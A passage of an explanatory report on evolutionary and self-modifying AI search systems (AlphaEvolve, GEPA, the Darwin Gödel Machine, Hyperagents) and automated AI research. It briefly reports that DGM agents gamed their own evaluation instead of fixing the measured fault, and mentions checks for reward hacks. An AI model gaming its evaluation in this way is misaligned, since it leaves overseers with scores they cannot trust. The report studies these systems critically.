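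These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved only about 5% of training time.

AlphaEvolve also evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, which wastes the rest of its capacity. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This claim has better support than most, because Google tested the rule in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured the saving after deployment. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the rule had already been in use for more than a year.

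Other claims are weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's TPU chips, but the company's white paper acknowledges that other design software independently found the same improvement. The white paper also says the kernel search replaced several months of engineering work, while the company's announcement says weeks.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also described a better policy for cache replacement, which decides what data to keep in fast memory. AlphaEvolve found the policy in two days, while earlier work had taken people months. Another change reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, reportedly doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The post doesn't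 explain how these gains were measured or how good the original code was, so the gains are hard to compare with the kernel result.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says customers should supply working code and the measures they want to improve. These requirements exclude any task for which nobody can write a program that scores results reliably.

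### What 1% of training time is worth

A 90-day training run that takes 1% less time finishes about 22 hours early. If the full run took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the saving would be 4 × 10²³, or about two-thirds of the computation that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train their 70-billion-weight model. At that scale, the saving could easily exceed the computation used by the search.

However, the effect on capability is tiny. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 1% more computation lowers a model's loss by about 0.05%. If a developer doubles its training computation every year, a 1% saving in computation equals about five days of that growth.

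A 1% saving doesn't compound quickly either. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% every year, training would take 0.99ⁿ of the original time after n years, which is 9.6% less after ten years and half after 69. With a new 1% cut every month, training time would halve in just under six years, but the search would have to keep finding new parts of the system to improve, because only so much time can be saved on each kernel. A shorter training run also doesn't make the next version of AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements unless the developer uses the savings to train a better model.

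Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months. To speed up AI development noticeably, such a loop would have to produce much larger savings or many small ones at once. Primer's evolved changes saved two-thirds of the training computation in one test, which suggests larger savings are possible, though that test was far below frontier scale.

### Taking evolution out

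AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model, a reliable evaluator and thousands of attempts, and any of these might explain its success without evolution. Novikov and colleagues tested this on two mathematical tasks by giving the language model the same initial program every time. This version did clearly worse than the full system with the same computing budget. That is good evidence for those two tasks, but the team ran each version only three times, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because AlphaEvolve's code is closed.

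Researchers have therefore built open-source versions. OpenEvolve reproduces the general design. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer candidates by choosing parents carefully and rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another version, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine with equal budgets. These comparisons can't show whether evolution is necessary, because all the systems use it.

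*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made the missing comparison between ShinkaEvolve and two very simple methods, much as Li and Talwalkar had done for architecture search. Independent sampling gives the language model the same task description every time and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, shows the model three that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score, and asks for 20 more. After ten such generations, it starts again from scratch.

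Each method had $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and all three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic prompt. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the nine show how much the results varied:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
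| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

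All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. These results suggest that building on earlier programs helps, but that ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection adds little at this budget. They don't support the idea that independent attempts are always enough.

### The problem statement and the prompt

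How people set up a problem can matter more than how a program searches. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a mathematical constant. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues tested three methods, and all of them lowered it to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions and make the calculations more stable, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

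The prompt also made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as where to place larger circles. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The hints made both simple methods worse, probably because they address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Giving each system its own prompt can therefore make a comparison misleading.

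People also did much of this preparatory work for AlphaEvolve. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the problems and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A system that could reformulate its own problems would be more open-ended than current systems, which search within limits that people set.

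### Searched scaffolds and a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether search could design better scaffolds for answering questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. They compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS (an earlier system for designing agents) with a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

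The searches selected scaffolds using the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues then tested them on the 2025 questions. Every scaffold did worse than the majority vote. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two sets, while the vote's fell by only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the larger fall suggests that the searches had picked lucky scaffolds. Each scaffold had answered just 30 questions three times during the search, so chance had a large effect on its score.

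When the team tested the selected scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Selection was noisy for all the methods, and retesting the most promising candidates before choosing a winner fixed much of this problem. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against noisy selection than against evolution.

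The simple methods also did well on two practical benchmarks. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised program-search system, on six of ten machine learning competitions, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Both simple methods needed a debugging step added, because almost none of their first programs ran. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

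### How far the result extends

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because the three methods together cost more than $70 per problem. A lucky or unlucky run could easily change the count. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how much results can vary between runs. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task that involved copying data between cloud regions, the system with the lowest average score also produced the highest score of any run.

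The budget was also small. With $20, none of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what evolution can do in a search that is good enough to set records. Gideoni and colleagues argue that their findings probably hold at larger budgets. They cite a later project, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems.

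The best larger comparison is *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, by Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026). They drew 8,000 independent programs for each of five tasks, four times as many as Gideoni and colleagues generated, and compared them with 600 evolutionary runs, counting tokens instead of programs. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt includes the parent and parts of the archive, while an independent candidate used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

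With equal numbers of tokens, the three evolutionary systems had the following scores relative to independent sampling, where 1.00 means equal:

| Task | Relative score of the evolutionary systems |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 |
| Copying data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 |

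In the scheduling task, one evolved program seemed five times better than the best independent one, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator did not check for missing transactions. Once the team required complete schedules, the advantage shrank to 2%.

The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, independent sampling did badly on this problem, while sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's published result. Small changes to a good program seem to keep improving it on this problem.

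A margin below 5% can still be important. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was less than 0.1% above the previous one, so a 4% difference on that problem is very large. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and independent sampling had almost levelled off, so a longer search might have widened the gap.

### How much evolution is needed

If building on earlier programs helps, keeping only the best one may be enough. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) of Oracle tested a method that prompts a language model for 64 or 512 changes to the best program so far, keeps the best result, and repeats. The method has no archive or islands, though they accept that it is a simple evolutionary algorithm.

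Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's published results on circle packing and on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by less than 0.01%, using open models with at most 24 billion weights. The longer of the two runs took 12 hours on eight GPUs. On a third problem, it scored 1.110, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.158. Comparisons with published results don't show which method is better when both use the same model. In Beck and colleagues' own tests, which used the same models for each method, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated changes to the original program on circle packing, but there was no significant difference on the third problem.

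They also tried using evolution strategies to change the language model's weights during the search. This raised the average score of the programs but lowered the best score, which is what matters for a discovery. At least on these problems, selection was more useful for programs than for weights.

There is some evidence that variety helps too. In *ParEVO* (2026), a system for speeding up parallel programs, searches that followed a single line of descent often kept patching a bad algorithm instead of trying a different one. Hill Sampling may avoid this by making so many changes to each parent, although the two projects worked on different problems. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which used 64 candidates per run, evolved programs for managing mobile networks kept improving, while independently generated ones improved little after the first few. But the comparison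 counted candidates rather than tokens, so evolution probably had a larger budget.

The benefit of building on earlier programs can also depend on the instructions. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) compared seven independent candidates with seven that built on earlier candidates, both without a research proposal and with each of three different proposals. Feedback from earlier programs clearly helped with only one proposal, which told the model how to make changes and when to restart. With that proposal, feedback raised the average score from 0.146 to 0.349.

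Google hasn't published a comparison of this kind for the kernel that sped up Gemini's training. The evolved rule only had to choose tile sizes, and its evaluator was quick and accurate, so thousands of independent attempts by the same language model might have found an equally good rule. If so, Google could drop evolution and keep most of the 1% speedup, but it would still need the language model and the evaluator.

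## Evolving prompts, scaffolds and self-modifying agents around a fixed model

A scaffold consists mostly of text and code, so a language model can rewrite it much as AlphaEvolve rewrites a kernel. Rewriting the scaffold is cheaper than training the model, and it works even without access to the weights. The evolved scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested on competition mathematics all did worse than a majority vote, but papers on other systems have reported much larger gains, usually from weak starting points.

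### Evolving prompts with GEPA

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that evolves them using written feedback. GEPA runs a system on a few training problems and records each attempt, its score and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses these records to identify what went wrong and rewrite one of the system's prompts. GEPA then runs the revised system on the same problems. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new version to a pool of candidates and tests it on a separate set of problems used for selection.

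One of the test systems answered questions by searching a collection of documents twice. The prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query and evolved into a long list of instructions for finding whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

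GEPA keeps every candidate prompt that has the top score on at least one selection problem, unless another candidate is at least as good on every problem and better on some. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves only problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves the same problems and one more. It then chooses which prompt to rewrite next, picking A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of problems on which each has the top score. GEPA therefore sometimes rewrites B, which has a lower average than A but may contain an instruction that A lacks.

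On four tasks, with the rest of the method unchanged, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1. Crossover, which combined prompts from different lines of descent, was less reliable. It raised one model's score by about a point and lowered another's.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, an RL method. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

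| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
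| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average was 6 points higher, and it used about a sixth as many attempts. Most of those attempts went into comparing candidate prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training problems to find its best prompts.

The comparison doesn't show that prompt evolution beats RL in general. GRPO improved the average score by less than 4 points, and according to the paper, recent RL projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The main GRPO runs trained only a LoRA add-on, although training all the weights gave a similar result. RL also did better on AIME, perhaps because instructions help less when the reasoning itself is hard. But GEPA's advantage with few attempts is plausible, because written feedback carries much more information than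 a pass/fail score.

### An agent that edits its own code

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) searches over whole agents written as code. A "meta agent", which itself stays the same, writes new agents, tests them and uses the results to try to write better ones.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the evolving agents make the changes themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it partly after a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks. Its first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and replacing their entire contents.

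Each of the 80 rounds of the search has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Show another model, OpenAI's o1, a record of one of the parent's failures and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents face another 140.
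5. Store the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

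The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were quite ordinary. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing specific text, retried when an attempt changed only test files, and made several attempts and chose the best.

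Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifying the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always modifying the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because one bad change can ruin every later agent. The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full method beat it by 8 to 10 points. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a method that kept only improvements would have missed it. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to account for such drops by judging an agent partly by its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in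 Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

Self-modification added about 10 points on each benchmark over letting the first agent make all the changes, as ADAS does. But the budgets weren't equal. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, compared with $10,000 when the first agent made all the changes. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%, so some of the difference on SWE-bench could be luck.

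### How much of the gain is real

The DGM's SWE-bench score is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the same 200 tasks that the search used to choose the best agent, and about three-quarters of those tasks concern one software project, Django. On Polyglot, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which is still more than double the first agent's score.

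SWE-bench Verified also has serious faults. OpenAI, which introduced this version of the benchmark, published an audit in February 2026 and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that, of the 138 problems it examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The DGM's first and best agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so these faults cast more doubt on the 50% score than on the 30-point improvement.

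The model that diagnosed failures had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so its advice might have contained hints about them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this. Their best evidence against such leakage is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. In a side experiment, some agents gamed their own evaluation instead of fixing the fault it measured. Hiding the checking code from the agents made this less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

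The DGM's search cost $22,000 and caught up with an agent that people had already built. OpenHands, an open-source agent that uses the same Claude model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The DGM improved without human engineers working on each change, but most of its 30-point gain came from removing weaknesses that its creators had deliberately left in the first agent.

### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

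The DGM can get better at modifying itself because its test tasks and its self-modifications both involve programming. An agent that improves at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing code. The step that turns failures into suggestions is also fixed, and its instructions are specific to programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including its own code. The language model, tasks and evaluator stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

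On the full Polyglot benchmark, the method raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. The team then optimised one program for two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot task, they optimised it on walking but tested it on raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median score of five runs on unseen tests, where higher is better.

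| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros exaggerate the improvement. A coin toss would predict half of the paper decisions correctly, and the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The fixed meta agent is also a weak baseline, since its only instruction was to modify any part of the code. The most informative comparison is with the DGM whose instructions people had adapted. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment shows that the system can develop its own procedure for making changes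 and do about as well with it as with one that people wrote.

The evidence is stronger that this procedure is useful on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions. Moving both parts of the hyperagent to the new task gave a median improvement of 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the meta agent alone, 0.10 for the task agent alone, and zero for neither. The evolved meta agents had added records of which changes worked and a memory of plans and lessons, both of which are useful for almost any task.

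The head start mostly disappeared in a longer search. After 200 rounds with the meta agent free to change, programs that began with the evolved hyperagents scored 0.64 and programs that began from scratch scored 0.61, which isn't a significant difference. A search that started from a good human-designed grader raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain but far smaller than the gains from weak starting points. The paper says that these results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

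### Predicting which changes will help

Testing every modified agent takes a lot of compute, so a system that could recognise bad changes in advance would get more from the same amount. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) adds such a forecast to Hyperagents. A program that calls a fixed language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier changes, then estimates how well the new agent will do on each task.

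If the predicted total is lower than the parent's actual score, the meta agent gets the forecasts and one chance to revise the change. Suppose the parent scores 0.30, the forecast for its child is 0.33, and recent forecasts have been 0.05 too high on average. The corrected forecast is 0.28, which is below 0.30, so the meta agent gets a chance to revise. The program then tests the new agent regardless of the second forecast, which also provides data for checking the forecaster.

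The meta agent also periodically rewrites the forecasting program. A new version replaces the current one only if it predicts the next few changes better. On Polyglot, proposed versions predicted better than the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons, when chance would give about 14.

Xie and colleagues measured progress by averaging the best score found so far throughout a search, which rewards finding good agents early. When searches with and without forecasts each ran for 40 rounds on Polyglot, the median on this measure was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without them, a 46% improvement. When they used equal numbers of tokens, the improvement was only 10.9%, so most of the apparent advantage came from using more computation. On 166 coding tasks that the search hadn't used, the selected agents beat the first agent by a median of 13.3 percentage points with forecasts and 5.4 without them. The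 gain over 40 rounds was smaller on the paper and robot tasks, at 3.9% for both combined. Forecasting appears to make the search somewhat more efficient, but it doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

### The limit set by the model

A scaffold can make better use of a model's existing abilities. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, a scaffold that makes three attempts and always picks a correct one when there is one will succeed 66% of the time. Tools and memory can also make new tasks possible, for instance by supplying facts that the model never learned. But retries don't help with a task that the model fails every time, and a scaffold that relies on the same model to judge the attempts may choose an incorrect one.

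The DGM experiments allow a direct comparison between improving the scaffold and replacing the model. After each search, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the first agent and the best agent without evolving either further.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (tested during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
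| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (tested during the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more than upgrading to the next model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor when both used the first agent, but 9.5 points higher when both used the evolved one. The evolved tools therefore remained useful with the newer model, which could take more advantage of them. The first agent's poor file editor may have held both models back.

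On Polyglot, however, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first agent raised the score to 32.0%, more than the whole evolutionary search had achieved. The evolved scaffold added little more than one point with each of the two Claude models tested. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvements transfer to other models, but the gain was over 90% smaller than with o3-mini. The search may have mainly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

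Evolved prompts transferred better between models. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average across its six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, about the same gain as switching to OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1 Mini, which scored 53.0 with the original prompts. Combining the two helped further. The prompts evolved for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

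Scaffold evolution is therefore a useful component, especially for developers who can't retrain the model or who have a new kind of task with no good scaffold. Its value depends on how much the starting scaffold can be improved, and developers may need to repeat it for each new model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to still require advanced tools, external memory and parallel work. They also suggest letting future agents rewrite their own training scripts. This would remove the limit set by fixed weights, but testing each candidate would then require training a model.

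## Automated AI research: how much of it is evolutionary search

In automated AI research, a language-model agent proposes a change to how a model is built or trained, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what to try next. Developers already let agents rewrite the training scripts of small models, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for later versions of their system. We need a stricter test for calling this evolution than whether ideas compete and the better ones survive, because that is also true of ordinary research by people.

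### A four-part test

We can call a research process evolutionary if it meets four conditions:

1. It keeps several candidates at once.
2. Later candidates descend from earlier ones, as altered copies or combinations.
3. A measured result decides which candidates survive.
4. Candidates other than the current best stay available as parents.

A candidate might be a training script, a network design or a data recipe. The second condition excludes a batch of unrelated experiments, and the third excludes a model picking the idea it rates highest. The first and fourth exclude hill climbing, which repeatedly changes one design and keeps only the improvements. Many researchers count hill climbing as a simple form of evolution, as Beck and colleagues do with Hill Sampling. The stricter test is more useful here because archives are a large part of what open-ended methods add.

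### One agent and one script

AutoResearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is hill climbing with a population of one. According to the newsletter Natural 20, an agent changes a small model's training script, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether it improved, and keeps or discards the change. The agent can run about 100 experiments in a night.

The basic loop meets the second and third conditions but not the first or fourth. A discarded script may remain in the project's file history, but the loop never builds on it. Suppose lowering the learning rate raises the error by 0.002, enlarging the training batches raises it by 0.001, and doing both lowers it by 0.010. The loop would reject either change on its own. A search with an archive could keep the script with the first change and add the second later.

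A language-model agent has another way out, because it may know from pretraining that the two changes belong together and make both at once.

### Agents that share results

Running many agents at once doesn't by itself make research evolutionary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which the company's Claude agents worked in parallel on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings.

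The score measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between its weak supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. If those levels were 60% and 80%, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

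The project kept several lines of work going, but Anthropic's account doesn't show whether it met the other three conditions. There is inheritance if one agent copies and modifies another's code, but not if it only avoids a method that another agent reported as a failure. It is also unclear from the account whether lines of work were continued based on scores or on the agents' own judgement.

Systems with an archive are easier to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all four conditions, and ASI-ARCH nearly does. ASI-ARCH is an architecture search that draws each parent from its ten best designs, but its fitness score includes a language model's rating.

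### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

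The comparison between models is informative, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. AlphaEvolve saved only 1% in Gemini training, but it started from code that experts had already tuned. In Claude's loop, new versions of the code build on earlier ones, and their speed is measured. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude ever returns to a slower version, so the task could be a long hill climb, in which Claude always builds on the fastest version so far.

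Anthropic's other measure, the R&D Automation Index, covers the company's real work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI either collaborated or led in over 90% of the work, and no measured area had reached AL5.

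Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The index also measures something different from the four-part test. An agent that writes one script from one prompt could count as AL4, while an archive-based search that a researcher steers closely might count only as AL3.

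OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but available compute had also grown a lot.

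People still steer much of this work. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

| Process | Keeps several candidates | Later ones descend from earlier ones | Measured result decides | Others stay available |
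|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's AutoResearch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's parallel safety agents | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research intern | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ASI-ARCH | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The companies may be using evolutionary search even where the entry is "unclear". According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. They could have been running a single evolutionary search or thousands of unrelated tasks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that research automation would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and the companies' recent disclosures do not show how much of it is evolutionary search.

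### Judgement and trials

A research agent can improve a model by choosing better experiments or by running more of them. Only the second relies on selection among trials. Suppose one idea in 20 works. Testing ideas at random takes 20 experiments per success on average. An agent that recognises half the bad ideas in advance, without rejecting any good ones, needs only 10.5. That saving comes from judgement, even if the agent then uses an evolutionary archive to select among the remaining ideas.

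Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, gave Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026.

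These moments favoured the models because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in each. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Nobody ran the suggested experiments, so these results are evidence only about judgement. The judge was also a Claude model assessing another Claude model.

Language models can also replace measurement. If a model ranks finished experiments by how promising they look, the designs that survive are those the model rates highly, and these may not perform well. This can be useful when a full test would take too much compute, but it doesn't meet the third condition.

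Equal-budget comparisons like those in program search could separate the two contributions, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account includes one for AI research.

### The bet on open-endedness

Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco start-up also called Recursive, is the largest explicit bet on these methods. It launched in May 2026 and says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms". Investors valued it at $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its leaders are Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led open-endedness research at Google DeepMind. GV, one of its main investors, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Jeff Clune.

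Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) presented the first results in June. The system runs many lines of research, keeps useful context from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. It then checks apparent gains for random variation and for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly). As described, the system clearly meets the first three conditions and probably the fourth.

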